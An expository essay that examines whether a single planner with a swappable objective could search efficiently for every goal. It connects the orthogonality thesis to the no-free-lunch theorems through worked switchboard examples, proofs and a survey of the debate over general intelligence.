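# Whether goal-independent search can be efficient for every goal

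## The claim that a capable agent could pursue any goal, and where efficiency comes in

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what goals it can have. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It has become a standard premise in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI because it implies that a machine could be intelligent enough to be dangerous without having good goals. The usual example is a machine with superhuman abilities whose only goal is to make paperclips.

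A common argument for the thesis divides the agent into a planner, which works out how to get things done, and an objective, a rule that scores outcomes. Replacing the objective makes the same planner serve a different end. This works with unlimited computing power. But real agents have limited computing power, so they have to find good plans without examining most of the possible ones. It is much less obvious that a planner could do that for every objective.

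### The thesis in its weak and strong forms

Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals (the things an agent wants for their own sake) as two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which excludes wisdom and moral insight. He grants that a very unintelligent system might lack the memory for a very complex goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Most importantly here, he notes in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It does not follow that someone who knew how to build a superintelligent machine could easily give it a goal of their choosing.

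*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares this wording with that of Bostrom's later book and notes that the book no longer calls the constraints "weak", as the 2012 version did. It objects that the qualifications defeat the thesis outright, since countless goals are too complex for countless possible minds. The objection is correct against the literal wording, but defenders had already conceded it. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong calls the literal thesis false and defends a restricted version, on which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

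The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. In the weak form, for any tractable goal, meaning one that an agent can achieve with a moderate amount of computation, there is some possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, that agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, and wanting the outcome adds no difficulty beyond working out which actions would produce it. He summarizes this as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." To make this plausible, he imagines aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to do at least as well. The strong form would fail if, for example, such an agent could keep its goal only by being too unintelligent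 to notice that paperclips are pointless.

So the strong form is already a claim about efficiency, though a limited one. The claim is only that an agent pursuing a goal needs no resources beyond those the goal itself requires, however hard that goal is.

None of this shows which goals future machines will probably have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects, with some justice, that people go from "any combination is possible" to "intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated". More recent critics tend to accept that any combination is possible but dispute the idea of a planner that can be given any goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a genius paperclip maximiser could exist but denies that intelligence is "a neutral engine you can just bolt onto an arbitrary payload".

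### An agent in exchangeable parts

Beren Millidge, in *Orthogonality is expensive*, describes the fully separable agent as three components. A world model predicts what would follow from each action. A reward function, which is the objective under another name, ranks the predicted results. The planner runs candidate actions through the other two and returns the action whose predicted result ranks highest. Writing *M* for the world model and *U* for the objective, the agent's choice is

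$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \, U(M(a))$$

that is, of all available actions *a*, the one whose predicted result *M(a)* has the highest score. If the predictions are uncertain, an average score takes the place of the single one. To change the goal, replace *U* and leave everything else alone.

The formula defines the right answer but gives no method for finding it. That requires search, the process of generating options and comparing them until one is good enough. A switchboard with 20 on/off switches shows how much depends on the search method. A setting specifies the position of all 20 switches, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, settings. An objective gives each setting a score, and a trial means choosing a setting and reading its score. The world model is trivial because flipping a switch only changes its position, so the example isolates the search.

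One planner for this board tries every setting and keeps the best. It succeeds on any objective without being changed, but it takes 1,048,576 trials.

In a simple case, the score is the number of switches that are on. The agent starts from any setting and reads the score. It flips the first switch, then leaves it if the score rises and flips it back if the score falls. It does the same for each of the others. After at most 21 trials, one for the start and one per switch, every switch is on and the score is 20. One test per switch is enough because, under this objective, each switch adds its point regardless of the others. If the switches interacted, the same 21 trials could end well short of the best setting.

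A rule of thumb like "look next at settings one flip away from the best so far" is a heuristic. More exactly, a heuristic is a cheap estimate that determines which options a search examines first. Good heuristics matter more as problems grow:

| Switches | Trials, one switch at a time | Trials, every setting | Time for every setting, at a million trials a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21 | about 1 million | 1 second |
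| 40 | 41 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | 61 | about 1.2 quintillion | 36,500 years |

The time needed to go switch by switch grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of switches (here the first power), while the time needed to try every combination grows exponentially, doubling with each extra switch. Computer scientists use this contrast as a rough line between feasible and infeasible, and no realistic improvement in hardware keeps up with repeated doubling for long.

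A very recent mathematical result falls between the two. The input to 3-SAT is a set of *n* yes/no variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, and the task is to decide whether some assignment meets every condition. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that any method for 3-SAT must take time exponential in *n* in the worst case. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that becomes a vanishing fraction of *n* as *n* grows. This running time grows more slowly than an exponential but isn't necessarily polynomial.

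This may make no practical difference. OpenAI had announced an algorithm of the same kind a day earlier. Stefan Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input of that size. For any board that someone could build, the table above still describes how much computation exhaustive search requires.

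### Why unlimited computing power does not settle the matter

Theorists have mathematically defined ideal agents that accept any reward signal. The best known is AIXI, which treats every computable combination of world and reward as a hypothesis, gives simpler hypotheses more initial weight, and adjusts the weights as observations arrive. It then takes the actions with the highest expected total reward across the weighted hypotheses. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under that weighting, but that nobody can run AIXI because it is not computable. Some algorithms approach it from below, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power to keep improving steadily.

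Armstrong uses AIXI and its computable relatives to argue that the thesis holds in the extreme theoretical case, but concedes that such agents are either impossible or would need an impractical amount of computation. Even in theory, there are limits on the goals such agents can be given. Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl, one of the computable relatives, can pursue only goals that are direct functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and that it would not be easy to give it the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world.

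The ideal agents don't need to decide where to look. The planner that tries all 1,048,576 settings is neutral between objectives because it skips nothing. A planner limited to 100 trials has to skip nearly all the settings, and which ones are worth skipping depends on the objective. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, therefore describes arguments from ideal agents as "simply dodging the question". Those arguments assume an extremely high level of intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis is also supposed to cover agents that must rely on shortcuts.

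Armstrong moves from ideal agents to real ones by supposing that an AIXI-like super-agent with goal *G* set out to design an AI that could run in the real world and would serve *G* as well as possible. If it succeeded, a capable real-world agent with goal *G* would be possible, even though the designer is fictional. He argues that anyone who denies this for some goal must hold that even a highly motivated human society with a million years and vast resources would fail at the design. That does sound absurd for paperclips. But the argument depends on the design succeeding. The super-agent would find the best limited agent for *G*, and for some goals that agent may still be poor.

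Yudkowsky puts the burden of proof in much the same place, writing that there is no known reason why agents that maximise worthwhile happiness should have efficient versions while paperclip maximisers do not. This is a good answer to someone who expects all efficient minds to be benevolent, but a weaker one to someone who suspects that efficiency always comes from exploiting a goal's particular structure, because that person isn't favouring one goal over another.

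### One agent for each goal, or one agent for all of them

"Efficient agents can have any goal" is ambiguous between two claims that differ in the order of their quantifiers, the words "every" and "some":

- For every goal, there is some agent that pursues it efficiently.
- There is some agent that pursues every goal efficiently.

If one agent could pursue every goal efficiently, then permanently fixing its objective would produce an efficient agent for any given goal. The converse does not follow, because each goal could have its own efficient agent even if no single agent could pursue every goal efficiently.

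The orthogonality thesis requires only that each goal have some possible agent that pursues it, and a different goal can have a different agent. Yudkowsky writes that the thesis asserts "at least one possible agent" across the whole space of designs, and that it need not hold for any particular architecture. A planner with a replaceable objective might be a single design that works for every goal. If no such planner could be efficient, a popular argument for the thesis would fail, but the thesis could still be true.

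Millidge makes a closely related distinction between orthogonality in design, where engineers could build an AI to optimise any given goal, and orthogonality at runtime, where a single AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. His essay is about the runtime kind, which he thinks is possible but inefficient.

An agent could handle a short list of goals by storing a specialist for each and selecting the right one when the goal changes. There are too many possible goals to do this for all of them. Even if each of the switchboard's 1,048,576 settings scored only 0 or 1, there would be 2^1,048,576 different objectives, a number with more than 315,000 digits. An agent that is to accept any of them has to work out something new when it receives the objective.

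*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a formal version of the switching agent, defining an agent as a rule that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. Two numbers bound the agent's competence. The failure rate limits how far its chance of achieving a goal may fall below an optimal agent's, and the maximum depth is roughly how many subgoals a goal can chain together before that guarantee stops applying. This describes a generalist realistically, since it allows for imperfection and for goals that are too long. But neither number measures computation, so an agent could satisfy the definition and still be too slow to be useful.

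Several arguments for the thesis rely on a general-purpose planner, even though their conclusion does not need one. The aliens' offer is persuasive because people can apply their existing planning ability to making paperclips as soon as someone pays them. Armstrong also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions. Attaching it to a human-level AI with goal *G* produces a superintelligent agent with goal *G*. This argument requires one oracle to serve every *G*. The oracle must also do so efficiently, and a predictor that judges any proposed plan perfectly can still leave its user with a million plans to ask about.

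### What counts as efficient, and for which goals

Efficiency can be measured in two ways. The first is the absolute amount of computation, or number of trials, that a method needs to reach a good result. The second is the overhead of generality, which is the amount a general method needs divided by the amount the best specialist needs on the same objective. On the counting objective, a specialist that turns everything on needs one trial. The switch-by-switch method needs up to 21, so its overhead is up to 21, and trying every setting has an overhead of about a million. When an objective is hard for every method, a general method may need an extremely large amount of computation and still have an overhead close to 1.

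The ratio can mislead because, for any goal, a device with the best setting built in beats every search. If we count such devices as specialists and ignore the work of finding that setting, general search always looks very inefficient, and the claim that each goal has its own efficient agent becomes trivial. A fair comparison either includes that work or tests both methods on problems their builders had not seen. Armstrong's definition of artificial intelligence is consistent with this, since it requires the ability to achieve goals "in varied and general situations".

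The efficiency an agent loses by being general is also different from the extra difficulty that the strong orthogonality thesis denies. The thesis would still hold if every goal had an excellent specialist and all generalists performed terribly, but an agent with a replaceable objective would then be useless.

How much an efficient planner has to cover depends on the range of goals. It can't cover all goals, because there are some that no agent can achieve, including a few of Yudkowsky's own examples. "Most goals" is a strange standard, because it depends on how one counts. Nearly all of the 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no objectives on the switchboard are patternless lists that can't be described much more briefly than by writing them out, and nobody has ever wanted anything of that sort.

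A more interesting range is all tractable goals. The question is then whether one method can achieve, with tolerable overhead, every goal that some specialized method can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* limits its statement of orthogonality to "any compact goal", which excludes the patternless lists. But a compact goal may not be tractable, since it can be short to state and impossible to achieve.

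The narrowest range consists of the goals that matter to the argument for AI catastrophe. MIRI combines orthogonality with two other premises, that builders will struggle to give powerful AI the right goals and that AIs with many different goals would seek resources and control. This argument requires only that some of the goals a machine might end up with are both dangerous and ones it could pursue well. A planner could meet that condition even if it pursued many other tractable goals badly.

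## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The widest range of goals a planner could have to serve is every objective that could be defined over its options. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that, averaged over all these objectives, every black-box search performs equally well, and none beats random guessing. A black-box search learns about the objective only by trying options and reading their scores. If it beats guessing on some objectives, it must do worse than guessing on the others, which is the tradeoff that "no free lunch" refers to.

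### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a finite set *X* of options and a finite set *Y* of possible scores. An objective *f* gives each option one of the scores. Writing |*X*| for the number of members of *X*, there are $|Y|^{|X|}$ different objectives. A search is a rule that takes the options tried so far, with their scores, and selects an untried option. After *m* trials it has produced a sequence *d* of *m* scores. For any two searches *a* and *b* and any sequence *d*,

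$$\sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, a) = \sum_{f} P(d \mid f, m, b)$$

Here *P(d | f, m, a)* is the probability that search *a* produces the sequence *d* in *m* trials on objective *f*, and each sum runs over all objectives. For a search without randomness, this probability is always 0 or 1, so the sum counts the objectives that lead to *d*. Each possible sequence of scores occurs on the same number of objectives, whichever search is used. Averaged over all objectives, all searches therefore do equally well on any measure that depends only on the scores, such as the best score after 100 trials. On average, a search that always moves toward higher scores finds the highest one no sooner than a search that always moves toward lower scores.

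Toussaint (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, calls the theorem "almost trivial", and simple counting proves it. A search without randomness always starts with the same option. To produce the sequence *d*, the objective must give that option the first score in *d*. Given that score, the rule selects a definite second option, which must have the second score in *d*, and so on. After *m* steps, *d* determines the scores of *m* different options. The remaining |*X*| − *m* options can have any scores, so exactly $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ objectives produce *d*. The search rule affects which objectives these are, but not how many there are. A search that uses randomness amounts to picking one of the non-random searches at random, so its average is the same.

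The smallest interesting case has three options, A, B and C, each scored 0 or 1, which makes eight possible objectives. The table compares a search that tries the options in the order A, B, C with one that tries them in reverse.

| Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | First 1 in order A, B, C | First 1 in order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never | never |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | trial 3 | trial 1 |
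| 0 | 1 | 0 | trial 2 | trial 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | trial 2 | trial 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | trial 1 | trial 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | trial 1 | trial 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | trial 1 | trial 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | trial 1 | trial 1 |

Each search finds its first 1 on the first trial for four objectives, on the second for two, on the third for one, and not at all for one. The same counts hold for a search that adapts to the scores. Every score is 0 until it finds a 1, so it follows a single order up to that point.

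All searches can perform equally and still perform well. According to Igel's *No Free Lunch Theorems*, any search needs (|*X*| + 1)/(*n* + 1) trials to find a best option, averaged over all objectives that have *n* best options out of |*X*|. On the switchboard, a typical yes-or-no objective gives a 1 to about half of the settings, and any search finds one of them in about two trials on average. If only one setting scores 1, any search needs about 524,000 trials on average.

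Wolpert and Macready point out that even when two searches perform equally well on average, one might beat the other by a wide margin on a few objectives and lose by a narrow margin on many. Someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters could then have good reason to prefer the first.

### Which sets of objectives the result covers

Nobody needs a search to work on every objective, so it matters whether the result also holds for smaller sets. In 2001, Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed that when the objectives in a set are equally likely, all searches have the same average on every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that any shuffle of the scores of any objective in the set among the options produces an objective that is also in the set.

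In the three-option case, let 100 stand for the objective that gives A a 1 and the others a 0. Shuffling can turn 100 into 010 or 001, but it can't change how many 1s there are. The eight objectives therefore form four groups, with zero, one, two or three 1s. A set is closed if it consists of whole groups.

The set 000, 001, 011 and 111 is not closed, because it contains 001 but not 010. In these four objectives the score never falls from A to C, and knowing this is enough to choose one search over another. A search that starts with C finds a 1 on its first trial whenever there is one, while the order A, B, C needs three trials for 001, two for 011 and one for 111.

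Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested a slightly larger case by running all 24 orders of four options on all 16 yes-or-no objectives. The results for the full set matched the theorem. But when Sroka built new test sets by adding and subtracting the same objectives, some orders became consistently better than others.

Closed sets are rare. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, proved that the number of non-empty closed sets is

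$$2^{\binom{|X|+|Y|-1}{|X|}} - 1$$

The binomial coefficient in the exponent is the number of groups. With three options and two scores there are four groups, so 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. With eight options, such as the settings of three on/off switches, and still two scores, 511 of about 10^77 sets are closed.

This rarity is only limited evidence about the objectives that people care about, because it describes sets picked at random, and those objectives are not a random set. Igel and Toussaint's other argument is better. Real options usually have neighbours, such as settings one flip apart, and the scores of neighbours are usually related to some extent. Suppose that, for every objective in a set, one flip changes the score by at most one point, and that at least one of these objectives has scores from 0 to 20. Some shuffle of its scores puts the 0 and the 20 on neighbouring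 settings. One flip then changes the score by 20 points, so the shuffled objective is outside the set and the set is not closed. The same reasoning works for a limit on the number of local optima (settings that are better than all their neighbours), if the limit is below the largest number that shuffling can produce.

Switch-by-switch search needs at most 21 trials on the counting objective because good settings tend to have good neighbours. Shuffling the objective reassigns the same scores among the settings, so good settings no longer tend to be next to each other. Across all shuffled versions, the same method has a 21 in 1,048,576 chance (about 1 in 50,000) of finding the best setting in 21 trials, the same as 21 different random guesses.

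Objectives need not be equally likely, either. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, shows that all searches perform equally on every measure if and only if any two objectives that are shuffles of each other have the same probability. In the small case, if 100 is more likely than 001, the order A, B, C is more likely than the order C, B, A to produce the scores 1, 0, 0, because the first order produces them only on 100 and the second only on 001. A probability distribution picked at random has zero probability of meeting the condition. Wolpert and Macready had partly anticipated the objection that the condition almost never holds. They noted that the equality returns if one also averages over all the ways in which objectives could be distributed, so a distribution that is uneven in some unknown way gives no reason to expect one search to do better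 than another.

Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result...*, restated the condition in terms of learning. All searches are equal exactly when the scores seen so far never give a reason to prefer one untried option to another. The scores can still be informative without helping the search. If exactly one option scores 1 and the rest score 0, each 0 seen raises the chance of a 1 at every remaining option by the same amount. To adapt one of Streeter's examples, suppose that 1,000 settings with the first switch on have an average score of 0.7 and 1,000 with it off have an average of 0.3. Anyone who accepts the theorem's condition must regard this difference as a coincidence and expect the same score from the next setting whether its first switch is on or off, which would be reasonable for few real problems.

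### Objectives with short descriptions

Streeter also considered objectives that a reasonably short computer program can calculate. A tiny program can calculate the objective "score 1 if the first switch is on". This objective gives a 1 to half of the 1,048,576 settings, so it has more than 2^1,048,565 shuffled versions. Fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs have a million bits or less, so nearly all the shuffled versions need a longer program. The set of objectives that a program of up to a million bits can calculate is therefore not closed, and the theorem does not apply to it.

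The gap widens quickly with the size of the problem. For options described by 32 bytes and scores of one byte, Streeter calculated that the theorem could apply only if we allowed descriptions of about 9 × 10^77 bits, which no computer could store. He also acknowledged that the theorem's failure to apply guarantees very little. It shows only that some search beats some other search on some measure, possibly a strange one, and doesn't show that any search beats random guessing.

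A weaker negative result survives even for simple objectives. Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2001). It shows that, for any objective on which a search is efficient, there are many related objectives on which the same search fails. Jansen (2012), in *CS4618 Artificial Intelligence I*, gives an exact version. Take any black-box search and any objective over *n* switches with *N* possible scores. Then there are at least

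$$N^{\,2^{n/3}-1}$$

altered objectives on which the search, in 2^(*n*/3) trials, misses the best setting with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−*n*/3).

The proof alters an objective so that its best setting is somewhere the search is unlikely to look. With 60 switches, the positions of the first 40 divide the settings into 2^40 blocks, about a trillion. A search that makes 2^20 trials, about a million, can visit at most that many blocks, so at least one block has a probability of no more than about one in a million of being visited. The altered objective starts as the counting objective, whose highest score is 60, but gives a single setting in that block a score of 61. The search runs exactly as before until it tries something in the block, so it almost certainly misses the new best setting. The other settings in the block can have any of the old scores, which is why there are so many altered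 objectives.

Many of these altered objectives are also simple. "Count the switches that are on, but give this one setting 61" is only slightly longer than the original rule, since 60 bits are enough to identify the setting. So no black-box search can quickly find the exact best option for every objective with a short description. But finding the exact best option is a demanding standard. In this example, switch-by-switch search still scores 60 out of 61 in 61 trials, which would be good enough for most purposes, though not if the hidden setting were worth a million points.

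In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) asked how much a search can gain if simple objectives are more likely than complicated ones. They measured an objective's complexity *K(f)* as the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, given the options and the possible scores. They made each objective's probability proportional to 2^(−*K(f)*), so each extra bit halves it. Under these probabilities, there is a free lunch once the set of options is large enough. An objective that gives a 1 only to the first option has a short program however many options there are. If the 1 is at an arbitrary position, the program must also specify that position, which makes the objective less likely. The two objectives are shuffles of each other but have different probabilities, so some searches are better than others.

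However, Everitt and colleagues proved that the average number of trials needed to find the best option still grows in proportion to the number of options, whatever search method is used. This is because some simple objectives are hard to search, such as a "needle in a haystack", which has a single 1 among 0s. Describing a needle takes only about log₂|*X*| bits beyond a fixed amount, so needles together keep at least a fixed share of the total probability however large the problem becomes. Finding a needle at a random position takes (|*X*| + 1)/2 trials on average.

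They also give a more general argument that applies to any search a computer can run. A short program can simulate the search on every possible objective and output the one on which the search does worst. The description of this worst objective is only a fixed amount longer than that of the search, so the objective's probability also stays above a fixed level.

These bounds limit only the average, so a search can still typically perform very well. Suppose that needles have a thousandth of the total probability and that a search over 40 switches solves every other objective in 41 trials. It would be fast 99.9% of the time, but its average would still be over 500 million trials. The real share of needles could be far smaller. Everitt and colleagues note that the constant in their general bound is around 2^(−100) for a search with a 100-bit description, which makes the bound mainly of theoretical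 interest. More usefully, they find that simplicity alone does not make an objective easy to search.

There is also a no-free-lunch theorem for learning from examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with daily predictions of whether breakfast will be tasty. Three days have eight possible histories. Any prediction method is right every day in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three histories, and wrong every day in one, so if all histories are equally likely, its expected error rate is one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that treating all histories as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show that the same counting applies when a learner uses past problems to learn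 which kinds of problem to expect. They conclude that every successful learner must start with some bias that did not come from data, and they recommend a bias toward short programs. As Everitt and colleagues note, such a bias is enough for prediction that is theoretically optimal in a certain sense, but not for efficient search.

### What the theorems assume

The basic theorems require finite sets of options and scores. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) argues that they cannot apply to continuous functions, whose nearby points must have similar values. Toussaint thinks this depends on which probability distributions one accepts as mathematically sound. He thinks the main point still holds, because no search can be clever if scores at well-separated points carry no information about each other. The restriction to finite sets hardly matters in practice, since digital computers represent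 only finitely many numbers.

The theorems also assume that a search never tries the same option twice. Many real methods do, and *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that this breaks the condition for equal performance. Repeating trials gives a search no advantage, because it only wastes effort. Wolpert and Macready avoid the issue by counting only distinct trials, and Igel notes that any search can avoid repeats by keeping a list of what it has tried, which uses some memory.

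A more important assumption is that a search is measured only by its number of trials. The theorems ignore the time it spends deciding what to try next, which can be long even when the trials are few. In Jansen's example, the objective adds up a weight for each switch that is on and a weight for each pair of switches that are both on. With 20 switches, a search can learn all the weights from one trial with every switch off, 20 with one switch on and 190 with two on. It can then calculate the best setting and confirm it with one more trial, for a total of 212. The number of trials grows only with the square of the number of switches. But the calculation is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it in polynomial time for every set of weights, and the known methods can take exponential time.

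Real planners most often violate the assumption that the objective is a black box. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, which uses the scores of partial solutions to rule out whole groups of options without trying them. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) describes a search guided by a language model, which falls outside the strict black-box setting partly because the model receives detailed feedback as well as scores and already has knowledge from its training. The paper still predicts that this search won't be universally better, and that it will only tie with other methods on problems where that knowledge doesn't help. An agent that can read the rule "count the switches that are on" is also outside the theorem, since it can turn on all 20 switches without any trials.

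## Whether the no-free-lunch theorems count against the orthogonality thesis

Several AI researchers have argued that general intelligence is impossible, and some of them cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof. If they are right, an efficient planner that accepts any goal looks impossible too. The full argument would go like this:

1. Averaged over all possible objectives, no search does better than chance.
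2. Intelligence is skill at search, or at problem-solving more broadly.
3. So no agent is generally intelligent.
4. So no planner can pursue every goal efficiently.

The first premise is a theorem, at least for black-box search. The second is close to Bostrom's own definition of intelligence, so a defender of orthogonality can't easily reject it. The weak points are the inferences to steps 3 and 4.

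### Who makes the argument, and what they conclude

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep-learning library, used the no-free-lunch theorem in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. He wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence" and that the theorem establishes this. He inferred that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, with an octopus specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human. He was not disputing that an intelligent agent could have any goal. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay at length.

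Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, took a similar position on a podcast in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that human intelligence only seems general. His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

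Two months later, a paper that LeCun co-wrote added the theorem. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject any definition of general intelligence that covers everything computable, arguing that no system with finite resources could meet it. They restate the theorem in terms of energy. An agent that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so an agent that concentrates on a finite set will outperform it. They also cite practical evidence that training one network on several tasks can make it worse at them if the tasks compete for its capacity, and that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, made its large gains by targeting that one problem. They recommend building adaptable specialists and measuring them by how fast they learn new tasks.

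Majumdar (2026) argues more formally in *The Relativity of AGI* that whether an agent is generally intelligent depends on a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Without these, Majumdar holds, the statement "this agent is generally intelligent" is undefined rather than false.

None of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis. LeCun even seems to accept part of it, since he said on the podcast that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things". In an earlier talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that can plan actions to fulfil an objective. *Orthogonality is expensive* makes the most direct connection between the theorem and orthogonality, attributing the great inefficiency of full generality to the theorem. But it still treats complete orthogonality as possible, at one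 end of a tradeoff.

### Whether failing on average rules out general intelligence

Step 3 follows only if a generally intelligent agent has to do well on an average over all objectives. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Steven Byrnes shows how strange this average is by describing a function whose outputs were set by secret die rolls, one for each possible input, so there is no pattern to find. Byrnes argues that inventing technology or planning in the real world is nothing like this. The theorem doesn't rule out an AI equivalent to the world's whole research community thinking 1,000 times faster, which most people would call superintelligent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in MIRI's reply, wrote that citing a trivial fact about random problems to establish limits on AI is "not a promising sign".

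*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the theorems don't really apply to the world, because if they did, general learning would be futile, which contradicts experience. Chollet and LeCun can answer that people are specialists too, which may be true, but some specialists are much less specialised than others.

Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet makes this precise with a ladder of rules for predicting coin flips. The narrowest rule always gives heads a probability of 73%. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of

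$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

so it starts at one half and moves toward the observed frequency. A person can also notice patterns, such as heads, tails, tails, repeating. At the top is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every program that could have generated the flips and gives shorter programs more weight. The table shows roughly how often each would be right in the long run if it always bet on the side it considered likelier.

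| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeating | Random-looking output of a short program | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| A person who spots patterns | 73% | 93% | nearly 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Solomonoff induction | 73% | 93% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50% |

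Each predictor does at least as well in every column as the one above it. The theorem guarantees that the order reverses on some other sequences, such as one that always does the opposite of what Laplace's rule predicts. Yudkowsky answers that the real world rarely produces sequences like that.

Moving from the fixed rule to Laplace's rule also loses very little accuracy. Over *n* flips, Laplace's rule gives the actual sequence at least 1/(*n* + 1) of the probability that the best fixed rule gives it, even if someone picks that fixed rule after seeing all the flips. For 200 flips, Laplace's rule does no worse than a rule that gives the actual outcome half as much probability as the fixed rule does on eight flips and matches it on the rest.

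Chollet had also asked whether a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body. Yudkowsky replied that the parts of the brain that control movement could be specialised in two different ways. They could resemble the fixed rule, which never learns, or a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. That version also begins at 73%, but after 1,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate falls to about 13%. Both rules are biased, as any successful learner must be according to the theorem, but only the fixed rule can't correct its bias. Describing human intelligence as "specialised" therefore doesn't specify which kind of bias it has.

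The ladder has two limitations. It concerns prediction, whereas a planner also has to search. And no computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the top of the ladder is general but not efficient. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) has a similar limitation. It proves that some algorithms do well on all structured classification problems, but those algorithms are computable only in the limit, meaning that a computer can approach their answers but there is no way to tell when it has reached them.

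Ebtekar and colleagues point out that for any predictor a computer can run, some sequence always does the opposite of what it predicts, and that another predictor, which takes about as long to run, gets that sequence right every time. Adding the second predictor to the first fixes this failure, but the combined predictor fails on a different sequence. Predictors can therefore be more or less general, but no practical predictor is completely general.

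### General intelligence, universal intelligence and finite resources

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis used "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models come close to this. The Decoder notes that he also conceded the theorem's practical point, that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning.

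Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people do not have unlimited time and memory. They write that under real constraints humans handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems" and feel general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

Being able to reach any goal in principle is too weak a standard. With unlimited time, even a planner that tries every setting of a switchboard counts as fully general. AISafety.info, an educational site about AI risk, cites a related observation by the researcher David Dalrymple that if only the worst case matters, brute-force search is already optimal and can't be improved. *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, an essay, calls an AI "goal-complete" if it can take an arbitrary goal and effectively steer the future toward it. A commenter pointed out that an AI acting at random would also reach any goal eventually. The reply conceded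 that an AI that steers extremely slowly is a degenerate case, so the definition is only interesting if "effectively" rules such cases out.

However, the size of the sliver is weak evidence of whether an agent is general in a useful sense. On a board with 60 switches, writing out a typical yes-or-no objective takes 2^60 bits, or about 144 petabytes. Nobody could give a planner such a goal, and the planner could hardly store it. Nearly all possible problems are like this. Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis excludes them because it covers only goals of feasible complexity.

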